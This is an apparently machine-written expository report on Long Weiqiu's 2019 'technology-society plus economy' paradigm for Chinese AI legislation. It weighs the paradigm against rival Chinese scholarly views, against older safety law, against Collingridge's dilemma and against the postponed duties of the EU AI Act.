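# Long Weiqiu's "technology-society plus economy" paradigm for Chinese AI legislation

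## Chinese technology law and the debate on AI before 2020

The "technology-society plus economy" paradigm is a proposal for how China should write its laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Long Weiqiu, a law professor at Beihang University in Beijing, published it at the end of 2019 in *人工智能立法的“技术—社会+经济”范式* (*The "Technology-Society+Economy" Paradigm of AI Legislation*). Long (2019) argues that lawmakers have for two or three centuries treated technology mainly as a source of economic growth, and that AI now requires them to pursue social aims alongside economic ones. A paradigm in this sense is legislators' basic view of what technology is for and what the law should therefore do about it. China had no general AI law when Long wrote, though scholars have since published unofficial drafts of one.

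Long came to the subject from civil law, which covers property, contract and personal rights. In December 2007, when Long was already dean of Beihang's law school, the school's news list (*新闻动态*) recorded a lecture by Long on the new Property Law and Long's attendance at a seminar on space technology and space law. Ten years later, still dean, Long lectured in Helsinki on China's future civil code at the invitation of the Finnish China Law Center. Long's move towards technology shows in the title of an article the school posted that winter, *数据新型财产权构建及其体系研究* (2017), on a new type of property right in data.

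### Science and technology law

Science and technology law is the body of law by which a state funds, encourages, protects and restrains research and its use. In China it rests on two main statutes. The Science and Technology Progress Law, passed in 1993 and revised in 2007, covers research funding, research institutes, scientists and the government's duties towards them. The Law on Promoting the Transformation of Scientific and Technological Achievements, passed in 1996 and revised in 2015, covers the process of turning laboratory results into products for sale.

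Both laws open with a largely economic statement of purpose. In the 2007 text of the Progress Law, the legislature called science and technology the primary productive force, a phrase of Deng Xiaoping's, and sought to turn research results into real productive forces that serve economic construction and social development. The 2015 Transformation Law defines transformation as the further testing, development and application of results to raise productivity, up to the creation of new products and industries. As an incentive, one of its central rules gives at least half of the net income from an invention that a public university or institute sells or licenses to the people who made important contributions to it.

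The laws also addressed social aims, but only through a general phrase and a prohibition. Both purpose clauses list "social development" beside "economic construction", and the 2007 Progress Law prohibited research that endangered national security, damaged the public interest or human health, or violated ethics. Most of the detailed provisions concerned funding, tax relief, ownership of results and rewards, all of which were ways to increase research and put more of it to use.

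Legal scholars had worked along the same lines. According to *论人工智能法的多维规制体系* (*On the Multidimensional Regulatory System of AI Law*), earlier research on science and technology law relied on market incentives to supply innovation with talent, funds and results. Zhang (2019) likewise observes in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* (*Regulation of the Economic Law on the Development of AI Industry*) that much of this research concerned development plans, industrial policy and the promotion of technology.

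### The economists' paradigm

Long calls this older pattern the "technology-economy" paradigm. The Chinese phrase, 技术—经济范式, is also the usual translation of "techno-economic paradigm", a term from economics that Carlota Perez developed, partly with Christopher Freeman. Long's abstract names neither economist, and Long's use of the phrase differs from theirs.

Perez and Freeman wanted to explain why economies change in long waves, and *技术—经济范式演进与资本有机构成变动* (*The Evolution of Techno-Economic Paradigms and Changes in the Organic Composition of Capital*; Yang and Feng, 2019) sets out the mechanism. Each wave has a key factor, an input or group of inputs that can markedly lower production costs, is in practically unlimited supply for a long time, and can be used very widely by firms. Iron and coal once filled this role, followed by steel, oil, gas and synthetic materials, and then by chips and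 memory. In the installation period, the key factor is still expensive and the industries around it stay small. The deployment period begins once its producers achieve a breakthrough and the price drops. The industries that depend on the key factor then grow fast, which enlarges the market for it. The change is complete when old and new industries share the same technical habits.

The inflation-adjusted price of oil, for example, fell by a third between 1949 and 1972, and demand grew more than sixfold from 1945 to 1972. Yang and Feng considered algorithms, data and chips together to be the key factor for AI, and they expected chips to stay expensive for a long time.

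A techno-economic paradigm of this kind describes how a way of producing things spreads through an economy. Long's technology-economy paradigm, by contrast, is a way of making law, so legislators can replace it with another.

### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. Zhang traces the plan back to the State Council's 2015 guideline on "Internet Plus", which first proposed cultivating an AI industry. The national five-year plan of 2016 and the five-year plan for science and innovation adopted the same aim. AI first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2017, months before the Development Plan was issued.

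The State Council's targets were mostly industrial. By 2030 China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan. The State Council also wanted ethical norms and rules for some fields by 2020, an initial system of AI laws, ethics and policy by 2025, and a fuller one by 2030. In a passage that Zhang quotes, it called for industrial, innovation and social policy to be coordinated, so that incentives and reasonable regulation would go together and the state would prevent risk as far as possible. It was therefore official policy to combine growth with restraint two years before Long's article, but how to turn that policy into law was still an open question.

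Many lawyers took up the subject. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (*A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research*), Liu (2019) writes that criminal law publications on AI increased sharply from 2017, perhaps because of the policy signal in the plan. Liu gives no count, so this is one scholar's impression of one field. Much of the writing was about whether an AI system could be a legal person and who should be liable for the damage it caused. The journal that carried Zhang's article opened 2019 with three pieces on AI law. Its editors said they chose the topic because they worried that people might misuse AI and might mistreat highly intelligent robots.

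### The legal debate of 2018 and 2019

Ma Changshan, of the East China University of Political Science and Law, called for the most legal change. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (*Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet*, 2018), Ma begins by observing that people now act in physical and virtual space at once, that they act together with machines, and that algorithms decide more and more of what happens to them. Modern law developed alongside industry and trade in a single physical space, so Ma expects problems with its concepts, the reasoning behind its rules, and its courts.

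Chinese criminal law could treat the theft of virtual game equipment only as a computer offence. Platforms such as Taobao write rules, punish breaches and handle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year, powers that older theory reserves for the state. After a self-driving car crashes, the manufacturer, the programmers and the owner may all face claims, but perhaps nobody will be liable.

Ma concludes that law must change in its values, in the relations it recognises and in its idea of a legal act. Platforms now hold private power, so the old opposition between state and citizen becomes a contest among three parties. Ma's remedies include a single body of law for online and offline conduct, legal rules written directly into software, broad self-regulation under state guidance, automated help for courts and agencies, and risk controls. Ma recognises that writing rules into software can go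 wrong. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers from private companies put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, and thousands of people suffered unjust treatment as a result.

These cases are good evidence that particular doctrines need repair, but weaker evidence that the law as a whole needs to change. Ma's boldest claim, that intelligent robots will inevitably become legal subjects, depends on a leap in machine self-awareness that Ma does not document.

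Yu Chengfeng, a colleague of Long's at Beihang, also saw a deep change but located it in the relation between law and technology. Yu (2019) argues in *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革* (*Paradigm Shift and Legal Change in the Age of AI*) that technology used to be an object that law regulated, but law now increasingly operates inside technical systems. Yu takes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that law works by not learning from violations. When someone breaks a contract, a court enforces the rule rather than revising it to fit the breach, so everyone else can go on relying on contracts. A machine-learning system, by contrast, adjusts itself to whatever people do. As platforms come to govern conduct through such systems, Yu fears that law will lose its function of keeping expectations stable.

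Yu's advice to China rests on a different argument, about where profit is made. Since the 1980s China had borrowed much of its private law from Germany, Japan and Taiwan. That law centres on tangible things and on who may own, use or mortgage them, and in Yu's view it suited a country that was becoming the world's factory. Competition has since moved to data, patents and technical standards, where large American and European companies, backed by their governments, have shaped the rules in their own favour. Yu therefore calls for more foresight in rebuilding the legal system, balancing the interests of social groups, and leading international rule-making. Yu regards influence over international rules as perhaps more urgent than technical progress. In the article, Yu says little about what statutes this would require.

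Zhang Shouwen, of Peking University, wanted to use economic law, an existing branch of law. In the Chinese division of legal subjects, economic law covers how the state steers and polices markets through planning, taxation, finance, competition rules and consumer protection. Some of its rules encourage activity, while others restrict or prohibit it. Zhang would apply both kinds to the AI industry, depending on the effect in question, because economic law has to weigh efficiency against fairness, security and order, and AI affects all four.

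Zhang lists several ways to encourage AI: development plans, subsidies, public procurement, the reduced 15% corporate tax rate for high-technology firms, and the removal of obstacles such as a provision of the Securities Law that, some scholars argued, held back automated investment advice. Zhang argues that state money should guide investment but the market should lead. Restrictions should address three harms: machines displace workers, lost work widens gaps in income and prospects, and risks, such as those to consumers' data, accumulate until they may threaten the whole economy. Zhang wants risk assessment, early warning and consumer protection to address these harms, with some room for a young industry to make mistakes, and cites the E-Commerce Law of 2018 as a statute that both promotes a trade and protects its customers.

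This is already close to a law with both social and economic aims, but the economic half is more detailed. Zhang specifies the instruments for promoting AI, down to the tax rate. Zhang also thinks unemployment could lead to social unrest, but says only that social and economic law should address it, without naming any measure.

Liu Yanhong, of Southeast University in Nanjing, thought that much of the new scholarship was a waste of effort. One of Liu's three criticisms was that lawyers applied the word "AI" to ordinary machines. Liu adopted a demanding definition, under which real AI can communicate, knows itself, learns about the world, pursues goals and creates. The industrial robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 did none of these things. It was running an automatic routine that somebody had triggered. Some authors also counted thefts from cash machines as AI crime, although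 China has had cash machines since 1987.

Liu also accuses scholars of inventing problems. After Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia in 2017, lawyers began to ask whether taking it apart would be murder. Liu regards the citizenship as a publicity stunt with no lessons for the law.

Liu's last charge is that legal doctrine, the patient ordering of existing rules into a consistent system, is giving way to quick proposals that ignore the rest of the system. Liu takes the proposal to punish robots as an example, arguing that punishment has to hurt and a robot feels no pain. The suggested penalties, deleting data or changing a program, are routine repairs that require no conviction. If a robot "pays" damages out of an insurance fund, the money still comes from people. And a machine intelligent enough to need its own laws would be unlikely to accept those drafted by today's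 lawyers. Liu concludes that AI leaves the foundations of legal doctrine unchanged and only raises the problem of how to apply them to new situations.

Language models now converse, write and carry out long tasks by themselves, so Liu's definition no longer excludes AI as easily as it did in 2019, and the dismissal of machine-written work as recombined vocabulary looks too quick. The argument about punishment depends less on the state of the technology, since a capable machine may still feel nothing. The dispute continues, and Sun (2026) reports in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (*How Law Journals Respond to Digital Law*) that research on digital law, now one of the fastest-growing legal fields in China, is still often accused of anti-intellectualism.

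Liu does not cite Ma, but the two take opposite positions on robots as legal subjects. Liu's position would also count against any argument that AI law needs a new paradigm because the old concepts have failed. It has less force against a proposal about what legislators should aim for, because doctrine starts from a country's existing statutes and China did not yet have one on AI.

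## Long Weiqiu's argument for joining social and economic aims

Long sets out the argument in the article's abstract, which Wuhan University's journal posted in Chinese and English on 27 December 2019. The argument starts from the technology-economy paradigm, which has a single dimension that Long calls "economism". Long credits this paradigm with getting new technology into use and making economies grow.

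Long thinks the pattern no longer fits, partly because of its own effects. In Long's account, legislators who focused only on growth neglected the social character of technology, and the risks to society became increasingly serious. This part of the argument is not specific to AI and would apply equally to pesticides or gene editing.

According to Long, AI has a stronger social side than any earlier technology because it has cognitive abilities and a huge potential for disruption. Its use therefore creates complicated and urgent demands for social norms, and people begin to worry about human value, Long's term for the worth of human beings. Long concludes that AI law needs a dual structure, economic and social, with four principles to match, and that it would then lead the rest of science and technology law into a new era.

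The case for treating AI law as the model for all technology law depends on two claims, that economism has bred risk in every field and that AI is unlike earlier technologies. If only the first is true, legislators should have reformed technology law long ago, and AI is just the latest occasion to do it. The second claim alone would allow them to write a special statute for AI and leave other technology law unchanged.

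Long's claim about causes has the least support. The abstract gives no example of a risk that grew because a legislature considered only economic growth. Technology may have become more dangerous because it became more powerful or more widely used, and even a legislature with excellent social aims would have faced some of the same risks.

Zhang Shouwen's work on economic law, from the same year, approaches AI through the economy. Zhang reasons from AI technology to the AI industry and then to regulation, so the law deals with the technology as an industry. This is close to the pattern that Long criticises. Yet Zhang also proposes restrictions, which shows that a lawyer can start from the economy and still support prohibitions. The approach works less well where there is no market. For example, a court that writes its own program to recommend sentences can seriously harm a defendant even though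 it isn't selling anything or competing with anyone.

### Human value and autonomous technology

Long's phrase for human value, 人的价值性, means roughly the quality of having worth as a human being. In the Chinese abstract, AI raises concern about human value, while the English abstract has "the insistence on human value", which sounds more like a demand that the law should meet.

Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, offers one explanation of why a machine's cognitive ability should put anyone's worth in question. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (*Humanism in the Age of AI*), Han (2019) argues that AI and gene editing challenge the unique standing of human reason and are changing human nature. Han finds popular opinion inconsistent because people deny that human beings must change, yet feel helpless and defeated when they think about where AI may lead. Han is more hopeful, arguing that people improve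 their own intellect as they invent and upgrade AI. Han thinks humanity will from now on have to take a conscious part in its own evolution.

On this account, human worth is closely tied to intellect. A legislature could then do little to protect that worth, because no statute can keep people cleverer than machines. Lawyers usually start from the idea that people have dignity however clever they are. Chinese civil law, Long's original field, already contains this idea. The General Provisions of the Civil Law, passed in 2017, protect the personal liberty and dignity of every natural person. Dignity can also be the basis for usable rules for machines. A German government commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that, when a crash is unavoidable, software must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition.

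Long does not say in the paper's abstract which of these ideas "human value" refers to. The legal one would support the argument better, because legislators can protect human value in that sense and growth figures do not measure it.

"Autonomous technology" (自主化技术) is harder to interpret because Long lists it as a keyword but does not use it in the abstract. It could mean machines that act without human direction, which would fit Long's remark about cognitive ability. Philosophers of technology have used the English phrase for the idea that technology as a whole develops by its own logic, beyond anyone's control. Chinese officials often use 自主 for technology that the country develops and controls itself. The first reading would lead to rules on supervision and liability, the second to public control over the direction of research, and the third to industrial policy, which would belong to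 the economic side of Long's structure.

### The plus sign and the four principles

The older paradigm's name, 技术—经济, joins technology to the economy with a dash. Long's replacement, 技术—社会+经济, joins technology to society with a dash and adds the economy with a plus sign. Long does not explain the punctuation in the abstract. It may mean that society comes first and the economy second, or that technology now has to meet social and economic aims together.

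The abstract gives little support for ranking one aim above the other. In it, Long calls the dual structure "economic and social", reversing the order in the title. Long also objects to *excessive* economism and describes the new paradigm as going beyond the old one, so the economic aim remains but is no longer the only one.

The order of two aims in a Chinese statute can matter a good deal. The Environmental Protection Law of 1989 required the state to coordinate environmental protection with economic and social development. In the 2014 revision, the legislature reversed the order, requiring development to be coordinated with protection, and added "protection first" to the law's principles. Officials therefore have at least some guidance about which aim to favor when the two conflict.

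In the abstract, Long identifies the social and economic aims but gives legislators no rule for which should take priority when they conflict. One of the four principles Long mentions might supply that rule, but Long does not describe them there.

### A driverless taxi service

Long's abstract doesn't work through an example, so the following illustration of the two paradigms was invented for this report.

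Suppose a company wants to run 900 driverless taxis in a large city, with control room staff who take over when a car gets stuck. Under a statute with only economic aims, the city would open its streets for testing, cut the company's taxes, subsidise charging stations and secure the company's rights in its driving data. Officials would still have some reason to care about safety, since passengers avoid a service that crashes and one terrible accident could close the whole market. But they would count an injury only for its effect on the industry. They would record a taxi driver's lost work as a saving in labour costs, and would leave out a pedestrian whom the cars filmed every morning but who never bought a ride.

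A statute of this kind would leave a real city's traffic, labour and privacy laws in force, but it would not adapt them to driverless taxis. A traffic code that punishes the driver, for instance, does little to regulate a taxi without one.

Under the dual structure, legislators would address both sides in one statute. The company would still receive its permits and lower tax rate. In return, it would have to show how its cars behave near pedestrians, report crashes and insure against them, delete footage it does not need, and perhaps contribute to retraining for taxi drivers. It would also know these conditions while still designing the service, when changes are cheap.

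Suppose the company asks to cut its control room staff from one person for every three cars to one for every twenty, or from 300 people to 45. The service would then break even, but a car blocking an ambulance would wait longer for help. A dual structure requires the regulator to consider both effects, but does not by itself settle whether to grant the request.

Later Chinese proposals include several ways to decide. In *人工智能立法* (*AI Legislation*), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) recommend setting a clear minimum level of safety and balancing development and safety flexibly above it, partly to keep safety concerns from expanding without limit and holding back industry. For the taxis, a regulator could set a maximum wait for help and let the company choose how many people it needs to meet that limit.

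Li Feng, of Shanghai Normal University, would give more weight to the industry. In *构建和谐有序的人工智能社会关系* (*Constructing Harmonious and Orderly Social Relations in AI*), Li (2025) also sees a conflict between safety and innovation but argues that international competition requires China to favour innovation for now, with moderate attention to safety. Li would keep binding law stable and rely more on "soft law", such as guidelines and standards. A regulator following this advice would probably approve the smaller control room and issue guidance on response times.

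Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (*Reconstructing the Purpose of AI Legislation around Trustworthiness*) that lawmakers who trade efficiency, safety and innovation against one another never get out of the dilemma. Wang would make trust the central purpose of AI law and coordinate the other three aims under it, since law creates trust by fixing rights, duties and remedies in advance. In the taxi case, this would favour published response times and a simple route to compensation, which are useful whatever the size of the control room. But the regulator would still have to decide how long a wait people can reasonably trust, which again means choosing between cost and safety.

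A safety floor is the easiest of these rules to combine with Long's structure. It gives the social aim priority up to a stated point and lets lawmakers pursue the economic aim freely beyond it.

Joining social and economic aims would not help where two social aims conflict. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* gives the example of long-haul trucking, where drivers are often exhausted and the roads are relatively simple, so driverless trucks could prevent many accidents. The technology's backers considered it ready but did not expect companies to adopt it quickly, because the drivers' unions strongly opposed it. Safer roads and secure jobs are both social aims, and in this case the technology would promote growth and safety but threaten jobs. The same could happen with taxis. Sorting interests into "economic" and "social" helps legislators notice the ones they have neglected, but not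 identify which groups are in conflict.

### The objection from older safety law

The starting point of Long's history is open to challenge, because legislators have written social aims into technology laws for about as long as modern industry has existed. In 1833 the British Parliament limited child labour in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. In 1852, after many boiler explosions on steamboats, the US Congress required federal inspectors to test the boilers and license the engineers. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of each self-propelled road vehicle, and set a speed limit of two miles an hour in towns.

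Twentieth-century legislators went further. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. China passed a Drug Administration Law in 1984 and a Nuclear Safety Law in 2017. The latter includes "safety first" among its principles. Patent law exists to reward invention, but it also has social limits. Since 1984, China's patent law has denied patents to inventions that offend social morality or harm the public interest.

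Courts also offered protection. *Law 3.0* describes the oldest kind of legal conversation about technology as one in which advocates and judges ask how settled principles apply to particular facts, even when those facts include a drone or a self-driving car. Someone injured by a new machine could bring a claim even if no legislature had yet considered the technology.

Long's best reply is that these rules belonged to other branches of law. Long writes about science and technology legislation, which in China usually means the statutes that fund research and bring its results to market. Separate laws covered drug safety, factory safety and pollution. Each dealt with one product or one kind of harm, often only after people had died. The officials who promoted a technology could therefore leave its consequences to somebody else. On this reading, Long is objecting that lawmakers kept social aims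 out of the laws that set the direction of technology.

This version is easier to defend, and it suits AI well. Drug law can cover a drug wherever people take it, but the same AI model may be used in a hospital, a bank and a car, and no single safety law covers all three. It is also hard to leave the protection of human value to laws that mostly protect bodies and property. However, this version narrows Long's claim about two or three centuries of technology law to one branch of that law. Long would also have to show that keeping the aims apart did harm, rather than that nobody pursued the social one.

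Nuclear power is a problem even for the narrower claim. The US Congress joined social and economic aims in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the field to private companies. The Act called for wide participation in the industry, to the greatest extent consistent with national security and public health and safety. That is very close to a dual structure, and it gives security and safety priority over participation, whereas Long's abstract has no rule of priority.

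The Act also shows how such a structure can go wrong. Congress made one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics came to believe that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. Legislators who adopt Long's structure could avoid this problem by assigning the two aims to different agencies within one law, but they would then need a way to settle disputes between the agencies.

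Scholars also disagree about which aim AI lawyers have neglected. *On the Multidimensional Regulatory System of AI Law* observes that risk prevention has become a major approach in the field of AI. It argues that a company can learn from such rules which uses are unlawful, but that the rules cannot supply the talent, money and other resources that innovation needs. It therefore recommends shifting legislation's emphasis from safety towards innovation, through an "AI technology promotion law" that would combine risk prevention with market incentives and guaranteed resources. Long's structure has room for this concern too, since the economic aim is still half of it.

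## Whether AI law should lead technology or follow it

Legislators who know how to rank safety and growth must still decide when to act and how much they can hope to control. Long's answer depends on the word "lead" (引领), which can mean three things. AI law could be a model that changes the rest of technology law. It could steer technology itself, so that engineers build some things and not others. Or legislators could act early, before a technology matures. A law can lead in one of these senses without the others. An AI law passed in 2040, long after the technology had matured, could still be a model for laws on other subjects. A law passed next year might be early but have no effect on what engineers build, because it only codifies what companies already do.

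Long's call for a new era shows that Long wants AI law to be a model for other technology law. There is less evidence that Long wants law to steer technology. The article's subtitle refers to leading "the new relationship between law and technology", not technology itself. Long also writes that the *application* of AI needs social norms, which suggests controlling its uses more than research.

Long describes AI as still emerging and the need for norms as urgent. This suggests support for early action, but guidelines or court rulings can also meet that need. In the paper's abstract, Long does not argue for passing a statute before the technology matures.

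### Steering technology by law

Yuan Zeng, of Shanghai University, more openly supports steering. In *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* (*Legal Responses to the Governance of Generative AI*), Yuan (2024) argues that regulation, and especially research on rules, should move a step ahead so that good rules lead to industrial and institutional advantages. Yuan observes that private technology capital is coming to hold the real power in digital space. If so, a legislature that declines to steer leaves companies to do it. Yu Chengfeng's earlier call for more foresight in legal strategy is consistent with this view.

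Li Feng thinks the law should follow AI's technical progress and improve step by step. Li argues that law and technology each create problems for the other and adjust in turn until they fit together. Li thinks there is time for this because existing law can still interpret and regulate AI at a basic level. Liu Yanhong had already observed in 2019 that Chinese lawyers were very confident in their ability to guide AI, but Liu doubted that they had found a rational direction for it.

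Another doubt concerns the law's tools. *On the Multidimensional Regulatory System of AI Law* objects that rules against risk do not themselves produce innovation. The history of car exhaust rules suggests that they sometimes do. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, although no production car could meet that standard at the time. The companies missed the deadlines, and Congress and the regulator postponed them several times. But from the 1975 model year most new American cars had catalytic converters, which the companies probably would not have fitted so soon without the law.

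Congress could demand an invention because anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon monoxide per mile. Legislators have no such measure for human value, so they would find it much harder to tell companies what result to produce.

*论人工智能立法的基本路径* (*The Basic Path of AI Legislation*), a 2024 article, proposes that the law steer only the uses of AI. It recommends that the law respect the autonomy of research, make ethics part of development and remove institutional barriers. For applications, it proposes new rights, delegated legislation and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. This division between research and application fits Long's remark about application. It is less clear for general-purpose models, because developers' training choices affect what a hospital or a bank can later do with the model.

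### Collingridge's dilemma

The main objection to early control comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people cannot foresee a technology's harmful effects early on, when it is easy to change. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

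Leaded petrol, one of Collingridge's cases, shows how the second half works. In the 1920s oil companies began adding lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed leaded petrol, and refineries and filling stations were organised to supply it. When American regulators moved against lead in the 1970s, they had to deal with the engines, refineries and filling stations all at once. The catalytic converter helped their case because lead ruins it, but the United States did not fully ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

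The first half of the dilemma fits this case badly. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and doctors publicly warned about the fumes. Sales stopped, then resumed after an official committee found insufficient reason for a ban. Officials were warned while change was still easy, but they lacked proof and a rule for acting without it. A legislature with stronger social aims might have required the companies to do more research before selling the fuel across the country.

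Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops rapidly, is opaque, spreads across sectors and can fail in cascades. Opacity makes effects harder to foresee, and wide use makes late changes more expensive. Rapid development has a more mixed effect. Legislators have less time to learn about each version, but a company can replace a model far more cheaply than a city can replace its roads. The exception is a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

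The dilemma is most serious for early enactment, because an early law has to rest on guesses. It also makes steering AI harder at any date, because a legislature needs both knowledge and leverage and tends to have less of one when it has more of the other. It has little bearing on whether AI law can serve as a model for other technology laws, because Long's dual structure is about the purposes of law, and legislators can adopt it without predicting what AI will do. But if they then write detailed rules too soon, legislators may copy the mistakes into other technology laws.

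Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep a technology flexible while its effects are still unknown. He did not conclude that they should wait. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境？* (*How to Resolve the Collingridge Dilemma in Generative AI Regulation?*, 2025) applies similar thinking to China. It finds that regulatory cycles no longer match the pace of the technology and that older tools predict risks poorly. It recommends clear duties combined with room for trial and error, public participation and regular review.

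### The dispute over timing

In 2024, editors at a Beihang University journal wrote in their introduction to a collection called *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (*AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility*) that most scholars now wanted to speed up AI legislation, but that there was still considerable dispute about the law's aims, structure and rules. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (*What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?*), Zhang Linghan (2024), of the China University of Political Science and Law, recommends that legislators begin with general provisions and complete the system gradually. This would let them legislate early without fixing too much.

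Mei Xiaying, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks conditions are not yet fully ready for a unified AI law. *人工智能立法的基本问题* (*The Fundamental Issues of AI Law*) (Mei, 2025) gives three reasons: legislators have not finished changing their basic ideas, law can respond to technology only partly and late, and a unified law for a new field has to be both novel and systematic. Mei adds that ideas such as algorithmic transparency and accountability will not form a coherent theory until researchers can open the "black box" of deep learning.

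Mei's abstract does not mention Long, but its first reason for waiting is directly relevant to Long's argument. Both think lawmaking needs new basic ideas. Long expects AI law to bring about this change in thinking, whereas Mei treats the unfinished change as a reason to wait. Long's view has some support from practice, since legislators often work out their aims while arguing over a draft. Mei's point about the black box is a weaker reason for delay, because a regulator can require a company to test a system's results, report accidents and pay for damage without knowing how the system reached its answer.

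In *法律如何实现动态治理* (*How Can Law Realize Dynamic Governance*), Ji Weidong and Zhao Zerui (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University criticise the European Union for relying on state regulation, the United States for relying on industry and Japan for relying on soft law agreed between state and industry. They think all three use law to carry out a fixed plan and overrate the ability of governments or markets to handle uncertainty alone. Rather than asking China to wait, they propose that its unified law set up procedures through which the people affected by a particular use of AI can discuss its risks, make decisions they can be held to and share the consequences. The state would first correct asymmetries of risk in the market.

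Ji and Zhao do not mention Long in the abstract either, but their proposal is the best answer here to Collingridge. Legislators can decide who must be consulted and when a decision must be reviewed without knowing much about future models. The drawback is that such a law settles few questions in advance. For example, somebody would still have to resolve a disagreement between a hospital's patients and its managers about a diagnostic system.

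In the interview *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University recommends "moving fast in small steps" by adjusting China's existing rules rather than passing one big statute. *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (*A Roadmap for AI Legislation in China*, 2024) uses the same phrase and warns that a one-size-fits-all law could do lasting damage. It proposes amending, repealing and reinterpreting existing laws in each field instead.

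Yao does not mention Long and does not oppose using law to steer AI. Yao thinks regulation both sets out what companies must not do and indicates what is worth doing, and that clear rules can promote innovation by reducing uncertainty. Yao therefore accepts some legal guidance but rejects a comprehensive statute. It is unclear whether legislating in small steps is fast. China's interim rules on generative AI were already almost three years old when Yao wrote. Yao notes that companies had filed nearly 800 models under them, but says only that reform of the filing system is worth discussing.

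Sun Xiaoxia reaches a similar position with a different argument. In *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (*Chinese AI Legislation: From Preventing Risk to Seeking Fit*), Sun (2026) objects to early, strict and comprehensive regulation because it treats risks from different stages of development as if they would all occur at once. Sun traces many of these risks to a mismatch between what a system has the power to do (能) and its intelligence (智), and wants the law to match both to the task. The journal's editors summarise the proposal as supervision that changes with the technology instead of relying on a fixed grading of uses.

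Chen Jidong's (2026) title, *制定即消亡？* (*Enactment, Then Obsolescence?*), is the sharpest statement of the worry that an AI statute could be obsolete as soon as it is enacted. The title is about AI statutes in general and does not mention Long's paradigm. Chen also calls AI legislation a "thrilling leap", the usual Chinese rendering of Marx's phrase for the moment when a seller must turn goods into money or be ruined.

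In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the American legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators should do much less. Dickinson describes a pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, as the Catholic Church did at first when it welcomed the printing press as a "divine art", then come to fear it and legislate. Dickinson argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that good rules require, and that large companies are well placed to shape the rules they do write. Agencies then face so many procedural hurdles that they stop updating those rules. Dickinson would rely mainly on the general law of injury, contract, property and crime, which judges can extend case by case.

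One of Dickinson's examples is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. The small network Bluesky left the state, and Mastodon reported that it did not have the means to comply. This is good evidence that a costly rule can favour large firms, but social media was about twenty years old by 2024, so the example is poor evidence against *early* laws.

Dickinson writes about American lawmaking and does not mention Long in the article's opening, but the argument would count against Long in all three senses of "lead". If general law is enough, legislators should rarely pass a special AI law, early or late, so other laws would rarely have one to follow. The argument is somewhat weaker in China, where courts work mainly from statutes and have less freedom to make new rules from individual cases.

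Others, including Wang Yi, still want a dedicated statute, which Wang would organise around trust. Justice Minister He Rong promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026).

### The EU AI Act as a test

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The draft focused on particular uses of AI, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. The heavier duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices were due a year later.

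*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties from those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of sixteen and twelve months. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

Yao had called the Act a cautionary example two months earlier, and the postponement supports part of that judgment because it confirms that the high-risk rules were hard to put into practice. Yao also expected later adjustments to be extremely difficult, but the EU changed the dates about eight months after the Commission proposed the amendment. Changing the categories and duties might still be much harder.

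This supports the case against early enactment less than it may seem to. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to comply, and the standards bodies were late. European politicians also worried about costs and competition. Software that ranks job applicants or borrowers was already in ordinary use in 2021, so for these systems the law came after the technology but before the standards and offices needed to apply it. General-purpose models are the better example of technology overtaking a law, but legislators revised the draft before passing it.

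The delay creates a problem of the kind Collingridge described. The 2024 text largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A later start means more systems can qualify for this exemption, and employers and banks will have longer to build their routines around them.

The postponement does not settle whether law can steer technology, because nobody can yet observe how companies behave under duties that have not begun. American carmakers also won several delays but still fitted the converters, so a missed date does not show that a law has failed to change a technology. The comparison will favour the EU only if the new dates hold and companies use the time to redesign their systems.

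The EU's postponement of duties under its AI Act is least useful for deciding whether AI law should be a model for other technology law, because the EU based much of the Act on older product safety rules. But the Act's stated purposes include both protection from harm and support for innovation, which is close to the dual structure that Long wants. When compliance looked too expensive, legislators kept the social duties in the text but delayed the compliance deadlines. The same could happen to a Chinese law with these two aims unless it specified in advance which duties may be delayed under economic pressure.

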